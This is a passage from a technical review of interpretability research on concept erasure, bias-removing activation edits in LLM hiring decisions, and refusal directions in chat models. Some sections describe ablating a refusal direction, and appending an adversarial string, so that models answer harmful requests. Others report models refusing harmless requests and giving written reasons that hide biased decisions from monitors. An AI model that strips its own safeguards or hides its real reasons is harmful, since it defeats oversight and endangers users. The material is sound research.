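Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that the method mostly hid the bias. They chose the 500 words with the strongest male projection in the original embeddings and the 500 with the strongest female projection. They then used a standard algorithm to sort the altered vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias in 92.5 per cent of cases, compared with 99.9 per cent before the alteration. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others.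 It predicted the original bias with 88.88 per cent accuracy, down from 98.25 per cent before the alteration.

Removing one direction barely moves most words relative to each other. If two words have projections p and q on that direction, removing it reduces their squared distance by (p − q)², which is close to zero for words with similar bias. So "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg found much the same in embeddings that other researchers had trained to concentrate gender in the last coordinate. On those embeddings, the classifier reached 96.53 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.65 per cent on ordinary ones.

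Some of this information may not be about gender. The most female-biased words included "petite", "mums" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-biased ones included "rookie", "burly" and "training camp". A classifier could score well by distinguishing words about family and clothing from words about sport. Gonen and Goldberg still consider this a problem, because a program that screens résumés could learn to prefer men from such cues without using the gender direction.

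### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, stopped choosing directions by hand and let classifiers find them:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors. Call its weight vector w.
2. Project w out of every vector: x ← x − (x·w)w/‖w‖². The classifier now gives every vector the same score. (The vectors it cannot tell from zero form its nullspace, hence the name.)
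3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and project out its weights too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common class.

The grammar experiment described earlier used this method to make 779 projections in BERT, and researchers have since applied it to deception. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word embeddings. A linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly before the projections, but its accuracy afterwards was 49.3 per cent, no better than guessing. Removing the directions learned in just ten rounds lowered accuracy to 54.4 per cent, whereas removing the differences between ten hand-picked pairs, such as "mother" and "father", left it at 80.7 per cent.

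But a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy. A nonlinear classifier of the kind Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one nonlinear classifier's failure is weak evidence that others will fail. The neighbours of profession words also stayed gendered. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the share of biased words around it fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that some of this may be harmless, since "chemist" can keep its male-biased neighbours just because they name other sciences.

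Ravfogel and colleagues tested how removing gender affected a classifier that used BERT vectors of 393,423 short biographies to predict which of 28 professions each person had. Removing gender took 300 gender classifiers and lowered the accuracy of these predictions from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent. It also made the profession classifier treat men and women more alike. For each profession, Ravfogel and colleagues compared the share of men and the share of women in that job whom it classified correctly. The typical gap between the two rates fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

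### The theorem behind LEACE

Nullspace projection needs so many rounds because a classifier's weights are usually the wrong direction to remove. *LEACE* uses a theorem to identify the right one. For vectors x with class labels z and any convex loss, the best constant predictor has an expected loss at least as low as that of every linear predictor with score s = a·x + b if and only if every class has the same mean vector.

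One half of the proof repeats the argument from the four-coordinate example. If the class means are equal, any linear score has the same average in every class, and a constant equal to that average predicts the class at least as well as the score does.

For the other half, suppose that there are two classes with different means μ₁ and μ₀, and that a share p of the examples belongs to class 1. Under logistic loss the best constant predicts class 1 with probability p. At a = 0, the gradient of the average loss with respect to a is

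−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

This is not zero, so a small change to a in the direction of μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss below that of the constant. The guarantee still applies only to loss, not accuracy.

A case with two coordinates shows how the methods differ. Let gender be z = +1 or −1, equally often, and let

x₁ = z + e₁, x₂ = z + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are independent normal variables that stand for everything else the coordinates carry. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and 2. The best linear classifier relies on the cleaner coordinate, with weights in the ratio 16 to 1, and is right 98 per cent of the time. Nullspace projection removes that direction, which nearly amounts to deleting x₁. A new classifier can still read gender from what is left of x₂, with 68 per cent accuracy, and a second round then deletes that as well. Nothing remains, gender or otherwise.

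Mean projection instead removes the difference between the class means, which lies along (1, 1). This subtracts the average of x₁ and x₂ from both coordinates and leaves (e₁ − e₂)/2 and (e₂ − e₁)/2. One step removes gender and keeps one dimension of other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), which proposed the method, reports a similar advantage on real word embeddings. One projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and it changed the nearest neighbours of fewer words.

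LEACE subtracts along the same direction but measures the amount differently. For two classes, with δ = μ₁ − μ₀, overall mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The inverse covariance gives more weight to coordinates that reliably indicate the concept. In the example, LEACE subtracts (16x₁ + x₂)/17 from both coordinates, which leaves (e₁ − e₂)/17 and 16(e₂ − e₁)/17. A later layer that reads e₂ from the second coordinate recovers 94 per cent of it after LEACE and half after mean projection. The average squared change to the vector is 2.47 with LEACE and 4.13 with mean projection.

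Among all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that make the class means equal, LEACE changes the activations least, as measured by mean squared distance. The same map is best for every measure of distance that comes from an inner product, so there is no need to choose one. LEACE doesn't take into account which parts of the activations later layers depend on.

The choice of map makes a large difference in practice. *LEACE* reports erasing part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta. The LEACE eraser raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. SAL, an older eraser that also makes the class means equal, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.69. Both erasers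 gave the same guarantee against linear readers, but SAL did much more damage, so an experimenter who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee applies only to linear classifiers, only to the edited vector, and only on average over the data. The concept can still be detectable with a nonlinear classifier, in other vectors, or within a subset of the data.

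Nonlinear classifiers recover an erased concept most easily. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), they still identified gender after LEACE with 96.3 per cent accuracy in word embeddings and 98.6 per cent in vectors of the biographies. LEACE had removed only two of the word embeddings' 300 dimensions, so the words mostly kept their neighbours.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found the same in image models. They used embeddings of face photographs from four encoders and tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. They measured the probability that a classifier ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so 0.5 is guessing. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5. On new faces it scored between 0.538 and 0.554, because class means estimated from a sample are never exact. A small neural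 network scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

Later layers can also recompute the concept. They may turn a nonlinear trace into a linear one, or an attention head may copy gender from another token position where it wasn't erased. *LEACE* therefore includes a procedure called concept scrubbing, which fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, and runs the edited activations through that layer before fitting the next eraser. Henry's joint ablations lacked this refitting. Concept scrubbing removes the linear trace at the input to each layer, but the layer's MLP block is nonlinear and may still use what is left.

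The hardest problem comes from concepts correlated with the erased one. Suppose that 10 per cent of the women and 1 per cent of the men in a sample are nurses, and that a linear score averages 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, whatever their gender. The score averages 0.10 for women and 0.01 for men. If LEACE has made the class means equal, no linear score can have different averages for men and women, so this one is no longer possible. Any linear score that still separates nurses from other people must give different values, on average, to men and women with the same job.

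He and colleagues prove this in general. When a task and a sensitive attribute are associated, an eraser that hides the attribute from linear readers both over the whole population and within each task category also destroys the linear signal for the task. Stronger erasers face the same conflict, because even a vector that is statistically independent of the attribute reveals something about the attribute to anyone who knows the task label, as long as the vector contains information about the task.

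Their main test concerned a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, which reveals treatment. About 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without. After LEACE, a linear classifier's score for detecting collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube with a score of 0.771, down from 0.870. He and colleagues then fitted a variant of LEACE that removes the tube's effect separately within each diagnosis. The attacker's score was about the same, at 0.767, but the score for detecting collapsed lungs fell only to 0.865. The variant needs labels for both properties, and an attacker can still infer a good deal about who has a tube from the diagnosis itself.

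Ravfogel and colleagues had already found this trade-off with tweets. They predicted whether a tweet was happy or sad while removing information about the author's race. The race labels came from an earlier dataset and were inferred from dialect. When race and mood were unrelated, the removal lowered accuracy from 76 to 75 per cent. When 80 per cent of the happy tweets and 20 per cent of the sad ones came from Black authors, accuracy fell from 84 to 67 per cent. Some of that drop comes from losing race as a shortcut. But 67 per cent is well below the 75 per cent in the balanced case, so the removal also took out useful information about mood.

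### Erasers that try to stop nonlinear readers

Hiding a concept from nonlinear classifiers requires a much larger change to the vectors. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* compares several erasers on the word embeddings, including FaRM and KRaM, which train a neural network to transform the vectors. These two reduced a nonlinear classifier's accuracy on gender to 52.7 and 53.7 per cent, close to guessing, but they also made the embeddings worse at their main use, representing how similar words are. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and people's ratings of word similarity was 0.70 originally, 0.69 after LEACE, and 0.57 and 0.58 after the nonlinear erasers.

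A more recent eraser, Obliviator, trains an encoder network to remove statistical dependence on the concept, measured with smooth nonlinear functions. The encoder can also use labels for a task the user wants to preserve. According to *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), the encoder may lose useful information if it is trained for too few steps. Too much preparatory training can also lead it to learn representations so complex that the smooth functions no longer detect the concept in them, which makes the erasure less effective.

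Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. An encoder e maps the activation x to a new vector e(x), and a decoder d must rebuild x from e(x) and the true concept label c. Training minimises

‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · dependence(e(x), c)

The decoder receives the concept separately, so the encoder can leave it out without making the reconstruction worse, but the encoder must keep everything else the decoder needs. If the reconstruction is perfect and e(x) is fully independent of c, then no other function of x that is independent of c retains more information about x.

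That theorem assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the concept. Nursing isn't independent of gender, which leads to the conflict that He and colleagues describe. Simai and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and report that small violations caused only small losses in a simulation. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the ideal conditions.

Their measured results on the biographies are still much better than Obliviator's. When the autoencoder altered BERT's vectors so that classifiers predicted gender with about 56 per cent accuracy, which is near chance, a new classifier predicted the profession with about 74 per cent accuracy. At the same accuracy on gender, Obliviator kept only 56 per cent accuracy on the profession, or 61 per cent when it could use the profession labels. With vectors from an open DeepSeek model and about 57 per cent accuracy on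 gender, accuracy on the profession was 76 per cent for the autoencoder and 50 to 70 per cent for Obliviator. In the earlier experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, accuracy on the profession was 80.9 per cent with BERT's unaltered vectors. The two set-ups differ in their details, but this suggests that nonlinear protection now lowers accuracy on this task by several points rather than twenty.

Two cautions apply when the goal is a safer language model. First, even if some trained classifiers score near chance, a better one might still recover the concept. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful content, because in the worst case the concept could be encrypted in the activations. Second, e(x) is a new kind of vector that the language model's later layers weren't trained to use. Simai and colleagues tested it with newly trained classifiers.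 To continue running the original model, one has to decode e(x) using some value of the concept, which puts that value back into the result.

### Race and gender in résumé screening

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had the more limited aim of stopping a model's hiring decisions from depending on race and gender. They gave language models real résumés from information technology, changed only the names and pronouns, and asked whether the company should interview the candidate. Each prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fair hiring principles.

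The instructions seemed to work in this simple setting. Averaged over the four instructions, the gap in interview rates between Black and White versions of the same résumés was at most about 2 percentage points in each of four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added the name of a real company, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With the same instructions against bias, gaps appeared in favour of Black and female candidates. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points on average. Deleting the passages about diversity from that description didn't change the pattern.

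Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering made the race gap disappear, but the gap returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. None of the written reasons mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. A monitor that only reads explanations would therefore have missed the bias.

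Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the four open models. They took their directions from a separate set of short, machine-written scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, in which race and gender vary and the rest stays the same. The procedure has four steps:

1. At each layer, average the activations over all token positions for each group, for instance the Black and the White versions.
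2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Project the two groups' averages on u and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move the projection of every activation to that midpoint, at every token and every layer: h ← h − (h·u − b)u. Do this for race and for gender.

Setting the projection to the midpoint rather than to zero matters for some models. In preliminary runs, zero worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, possibly because Gemma-3's activations are unusually large.

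The table gives the gaps with Meta's description in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap favours Black or female candidates. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Model | Race gap before | Race gap after | Gender gap before | Gender gap after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% |
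| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 73.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 79.9% | 79.8% |

The edit clearly works on race, and it reduces general ability only slightly, except in Gemma-3 12B. But the averages look better than the individual results because gaps in opposite directions cancel. With one instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B accepted 124 of 222 female versions and 112 of 222 male ones, a gap of 5.4 points, compared with 3.6 before the edit. With another, it accepted male versions more often, by 3.2 points.

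The edit also changed the models' overall acceptance rates. With Meta's description, Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5 to 67.0 per cent, and Mistral's fell from 39.7 to 32.9 per cent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't be the whole explanation. With the shortest instruction, Gemma-3 12B accepted 43 per cent of White and 56 per cent of Black candidates before the edit, and 72 and 73 per cent after it. Closing the gap did not require raising both rates so far. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, no model's acceptance rate moved by more than 1.8 points, so an employer who tested the edit only there would not have expected Gemma-3 12B's rise of 13.5 points with Meta's description. Karvonen and Marks do not report a control with random directions, which would show how much of the shift comes from editing every layer,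 whichever direction is erased.

The best evidence that the directions capture more than names comes from another test, in which Karvonen and Marks removed the names and instead listed membership in a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black, while Georgetown and Emory have mostly White students. Gemma-3 12B and Mistral both favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, by 7.6 points on average. After the edit, the gap was about 1 point for Mistral and 2 points for Gemma-3 12B, now in favour of candidates from the mostly White colleges. A college can suggest things other than race, such as prestige, but the directions came from scenarios unrelated to colleges.

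### Why the decision can change while the concept stays readable

Karvonen and Marks do not claim to have erased race or gender, and their edit doesn't satisfy the condition in LEACE's theorem, which is that the groups have equal means. Suppose two groups' means differ by (1, 1), and the two coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 2. The edit removes the direction of (1, 0.5), which leaves a difference of (−0.2, 0.4), so a new linear classifier could still tell the groups apart.

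Equal treatment requires much less than erasure. Let ℓ(h) be the model's logit for "Yes" minus its logit for "No", which the layers after the edit compute from the edited activation h. If the same résumé with two different names gives activations h₁ and h₂, the decision is the same when ℓ(h₁) and ℓ(h₂) have the same sign. This constrains one function with fixed weights, whereas erasure must prevent every function in a class from recovering the attribute, including functions trained later on the edited activations. A probe can learn to recover gender by multiplying two coordinates, but the model's later layers do so only if their existing weights perform that multiplication.

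The biography experiment in *LEACE* shows how much the effect of erasure depends on whether the classifier can adapt. Erasing gender from BERT's vectors reduced the typical gap in how often a classifier recognised men's and women's professions from 0.198 to 0.084, while its accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. Retraining the classifier on the same erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent, but the gap rose to 0.158. The new classifier was still linear and had found other cues that go with gender within a profession. A company that fine-tunes its hiring model after editing it could undo the edit in the same way, though Karvonen and Marks did not test this.

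The examples Karvonen and Marks chose also avoid much of the conflict between erasing a concept and keeping what correlates with it. In the biographies, men and women differ on average in profession as well as gender, so the difference between class means contains some of both, and removing it makes profession predictions less accurate. Karvonen and Marks took their directions from scenarios in which little besides race and gender varied, so the difference should contain far less about qualifications. They also tested identical résumés with different names. A model passes that test if its answer doesn't depend on the name, even if it still uses experience or skills that are more common in one group.

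The later layers can behave differently on another prompt even when they are fixed, because the prompt affects which information they use. Nguyen and Tan removed a subspace for race from two smaller models and roughly halved the bias, but the removal carried over poorly to prompts with a different template. Karvonen and Marks later chose directions from artificial scenarios, partly to test whether their edit would carry over to different prompts. It held up across descriptions of two companies, with and without the demand for the top 10 per cent. But all the tests used information technology résumés, yes-or-no answers and two values each for race and gender, and the prompts mostly lacked the detailed job descriptions that a real employer would supply.

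## Refusal: many directions behind one behaviour

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have claimed a single direction more strongly for refusal than for any other behaviour. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They found a direction in each model by subtracting its average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the residual stream made the models answer many harmful requests that they had almost always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

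Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They also found some evidence that a model uses it without any intervention. Appending a particular string of characters to harmful requests got Qwen 1.8B to answer them, and lowered the cosine similarity between its activations and the direction to about the level for harmless instructions. Random strings of the same length left the similarity high.

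The experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's title. Arditi and colleagues computed candidate directions at many places in each model and kept the one that controlled refusal best, which shows that such a direction exists but doesn't rule out others. The models were only supposed to refuse harmful requests, so the experiments didn't test refusals for other reasons. They also acknowledged that they did not know what the direction meant, since it could stand for "harm" or "danger".

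In one family of models, the direction wasn't fully necessary for refusal, and something else in the model could evidently still produce it. With the direction removed, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to only 4.4 per cent of a second set of harmful requests when its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) came first, compared with 62.9 per cent when that prompt was left out.

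### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions with the same two effects. They searched by optimisation instead of averaging, and penalised any direction whose removal changed the answers to harmless requests. They then extended the search from single directions to whole regions. A cone of n dimensions consists of every vector

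r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

except zero, where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular unit vectors. With two of them, the cone is a quarter of a plane. It excludes negative multiples because −b₁ would weaken refusal where b₁ strengthens it.

To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 random directions from it and removed each one by itself. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions in a cone had less effect, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four. They suggest that larger models have room for more of these directions because their residual streams have more dimensions.

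Two directions in a cone can be quite different and still have the same effect on refusal. The direction through the middle of a five-dimensional cone has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each of the five edges, so removing it leaves each edge with 89 per cent of its length. Yet removing any one direction is enough to weaken refusal, so the edges are not backups for one another, unlike the backup heads in factual recall.

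But a five-dimensional cone does not necessarily reflect five mechanisms, because a single readout would also produce a cone. Suppose later layers compute a score w·h, and the model refuses when the score passes a threshold. Adding αv raises the score by α(w·v), so every direction with a positive w·v makes refusal more likely. Half of all directions meet this condition, though most of them have little effect. Removing v changes the score by −(h·v)(w·v), so removing any of a whole range of directions lowers the score.

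Wollschläger and colleagues therefore asked whether the directions act independently. Being perpendicular doesn't guarantee this, because the layers in between are nonlinear. The researchers found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-of-means one, and removing either of them changed how strongly later activations expressed the other. They call two directions λ and μ representationally independent if this does not happen at any layer l:

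cos(h_l, λ) = cos(h_l without μ, λ)

cos(h_l, μ) = cos(h_l without λ, μ)

Here "h_l without μ" is the activation at layer l after projecting μ out at every layer up to that point. Several directions nearly met this condition with the difference-of-means direction and with each other, and still affected refusal more than random directions did. Each new direction had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together had more effect than removing one. Removing several difference-of-means directions taken from different layers had no more effect than removing one, which suggests that those were versions of the same direction.

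This is better evidence for several carriers than the cones are, but the definition only concerns whether two directions disturb each other. The same later layers could still read both and add them up. The search also optimised every direction to produce the same kind of target text, which the researchers had generated by intervening with the difference-of-means direction. It was therefore unlikely to find refusals that happen for a different reason, and Wollschläger and colleagues list the shared targets as a limitation.

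### Eleven kinds of refusal

A model may also decline because a request is unclear or beyond its abilities. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern ability. "Unsupported" requests need something the model can't do, such as transcribing a recording, and "humanizing" requests treat it as a person ("Why did you hit me?"). Two more cover requests that are incomplete or too ambiguous to answer. The last comes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that sound harmful).

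For each kind, the researchers computed a difference-of-means direction from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer. In Gemma, the cosines between the 11 directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for crimes and hate speech were nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and XSTest were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling error can't explain such differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind had cosines of at least 0.95 on average. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for ability and unclear requests.

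The XSTest direction contrasts the benchmark's unsafe prompts with its harmless ones, so it doesn't represent over-refusal, despite its label. When Joad and colleagues instead compared harmless prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered, the resulting direction had a cosine of only about 0.1 with the one for harmful requests and varied more between samples. This fits the finding in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) that one direction covers harmful requests fairly well, while mistaken refusals have directions that depend on the task.

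The steering test used 200 prompts, 50 from each of four groups: harmful prompts the model refuses, harmful prompts it answers, harmless prompts it refuses, and harmless prompts it answers. So without steering, the model refuses half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. Strong steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92 per cent of each. On Llama and Qwen, ten of the directions raised both rates to at least 85 per cent. The direction for incomplete requests raised them to only 65 and 70 per cent on Llama and had no visible effect on Qwen.

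Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob, since more refusal of harmful prompts always came with more refusal of harmless ones. The directions give similar results partly because strong steering makes the model refuse nearly everything. At 30 per cent of full strength, Gemma refused 91 to 99 per cent of harmful prompts whichever direction the researchers used, but its refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 38 per cent for three non-safety directions to 82 per cent for professional advice. The researchers acknowledge that the curves differ at moderate strength, so "nearly the same trade-off" is most accurate when steering is strong.

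The directions also changed the reasons models gave for refusing. Steered along the humanizing direction, Gemma answered a question about how to steal from an old lady by saying that it was an AI assistant and not capable of theft. Steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it said that it didn't understand the question. Across 25 harmful prompts, all of Gemma's answers under the humanizing direction cited its own limits, and 76 per cent of its answers under the direction for incomplete requests cited confusion. The pattern was weaker in the other two models, where the most common reason under the humanizing direction was still safety.

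### What remains after removing the safety direction

A direction that can cause every kind of refusal is not necessarily responsible for all of them. Joad and colleagues removed one direction derived from safety prompts, then tested the models on 47 prompts of each kind they should refuse. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the models still refused.

| Kind of request | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
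|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | 45 | 40 | 47 |
| Unsupported | 45 | 38 | 28 |
| Indeterminate | 45 | 49 | 28 |
| Incomplete | 34 | 11 | 15 |
| Safety concerns (CoCoNot) | 15 | 43 | 17 |
| General safety (WildGuardMix) | 11 | 15 | 2 |
| Crimes | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Hate speech | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Professional advice | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| XSTest | 4 | 30 | 6 |

Roughly 30 to 50 per cent of refusals remained in each of the four non-safety categories, except for incomplete requests on Llama and Qwen. Most safety refusals disappeared, though Llama's results were again less consistent than the others'. Only the Gemma column properly compares refusals before and after the intervention, because the researchers chose prompts that the unaltered Gemma refused and used them for all three models. A low number for Qwen might mean that Qwen never refused those prompts.

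The non-safety refusals also fell by about half in Gemma, so they were not fully separate from the safety ones. Joad and colleagues see this as evidence of a shared component. In support of this, removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 35 to 46 per cent of refusals into answers, on average, in the three models. Removing any one of the 11 separate directions turned at most 14 per cent of Gemma's refusals into answers, and 4 per cent or less for ten of them. Adding any one of the 11 could make Gemma refuse, so in that model a direction can be sufficient for refusal without being anywhere near necessary. The safety direction in the table also came from harmful and harmless prompts, so the choice of examples evidently matters a great deal.

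Joad and colleagues tested whether the 11 directions reflect the subjects of the prompts instead of the reasons for refusing. They had a language model label the subject of every prompt. Each kind of refusal covered many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all 11. They also had a model rewrite prompts to keep the subject but change the likely reason for refusing, and then computed new directions. When safety prompts were rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of refusals that cited ability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites added four to seven refusals with the intended reason, and two had no effect. Subject alone probably doesn't explain the geometry, but these results only modestly support the claim that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing.

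### A shared core and specialised features

Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to break the directions into features. For each kind of refusal, they ranked features by how much more often each was active just before the model's reply on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. In Gemma, the dictionary had 16,384 features, and all 11 kinds of refusal shared between 878 and 893 of their top 1,000, depending on the layer. The other top features belonged to one or a few kinds, such as legal disclaimers or terse replies that the request makes no sense.

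This fits the steering results. If the directions are different mixtures of mostly the same features, steering along any of them activates the shared features, while the specialised features affect the wording. Steering along the average direction of ten top features raised refusal in much the same way, but steering with ten random features had a much weaker and less regular effect.

The size of the shared core is less certain. Few features are active at any one token, so a list of 1,000 may include many that have little to do with refusal. The features' names are also unreliable. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 name each feature from the prompts that activated it most. GPT-4 named one feature "Commissioned public-harm communications" on the combined data, but described it as a request for an unsupported format on another subset. Some features in a list described as the safety core could therefore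 also respond to innocent requests.

### From one control to one cause

We can reproduce most of these results with three coordinates. Let the first stand for harm, the second for missing information and the third for something that both kinds of refusal share:

- harmful request: h = (1, 0, 1)
- incomplete request: h = (0, 1, 1)
- ordinary request: h = (0, 0, 0)

Suppose the model refuses when the coordinates sum to more than 0.5. The difference-of-means directions from ordinary requests to the first two kinds are r₁ = (1, 0, 1)/√2 and r₂ = (0, 1, 1)/√2. Their cosine is 0.5.

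Adding αr₁ or αr₂ raises the sum by √2·α on every request, so the two are identical as controls for whether the model refuses. Removing r₁ from a harmful request leaves (0, 0, 0), and the model answers. But removing r₁ from an incomplete request leaves (−0.5, 1, 0.5), whose sum is 1, so the model still refuses, although by a smaller margin. Real requests would scatter around these values, so only some would fall below the threshold.

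An experimenter who tested only harmful and ordinary requests would find r₁ both necessary and sufficient for refusal, and might conclude that refusal has a single cause. Steering does show that r₁ raises the score that decides refusal, and removal shows that r₁ is necessary for refusing harmful requests, but neither test rules out a second cause that these requests didn't trigger. If a later layer also chooses the explanation by comparing the first two coordinates, then steering strongly enough along r₂ on a harmful request makes the model give confusion as its reason for refusing, as Gemma did.

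Evidence from inside the network supports the idea that different refusal vectors act through one mechanism. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) obtained three refusal vectors for each of two small models, one as a difference of means and two by training. The cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.10 to 0.42. They then traced each vector's effect through the connections between later components. About a tenth of the connections reproduced 85 per cent of the difference-of-means vector's effect. The sets of connections found for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90 per cent or more, and a set found with one vector also reproduced most of another's effect. Random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10 per cent of the effect.

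The vectors worked mainly by changing what attention heads copy rather than which tokens they attend to. When Cheng and colleagues fixed the attention pattern at its unsteered values, steering lost only 8.83 per cent of its performance. However, all three vectors targeted refusal of harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether refusals of unclear requests use the same connections.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general argument against reading a concept off a steering vector. For small α, the model's logits after steering are approximately

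logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv

where the matrix J gives the response of each logit to a small change in h. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect to this approximation. Output alone can't tell us which of them the model uses.

How much this matters depends on how many directions later layers ignore, and J changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five other traits, including formality and truthfulness, on two models. Vectors from two different methods had nearly equal effects, although their cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. But the effects could also be nearly equal because both vectors barely steer the model. That possibility is hard to dismiss because the pair with a cosine of −0.54 points in roughly opposite directions, so the experiment is less convincing than the algebra.

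Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that in one such model, both this text and the residual stream carry refusal, which makes simple steering less effective. After an intervention on the activations, the model may still recover the decision to refuse from the text it has already written.

### Harmfulness and refusal

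Even for harmful requests alone, a model could represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with markers that chat software adds. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations were closer to those for other harmful requests at the first position, and to those for other accepted requests at the second. When the model refused a harmless request, its activations were closer to those for other harmless requests at the first position, and to those for other refused requests at the second. So the activations at the end of the request mostly reflected whether it was harmful, and a few tokens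 later they mostly reflected whether the model would refuse.

Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. They report that the cosine between the two was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, although steering along either made models refuse harmless requests. The low cosine alone is weak evidence that the two concepts are separate, because a single concept could also have different directions at different positions, as Henry found it does at different layers.

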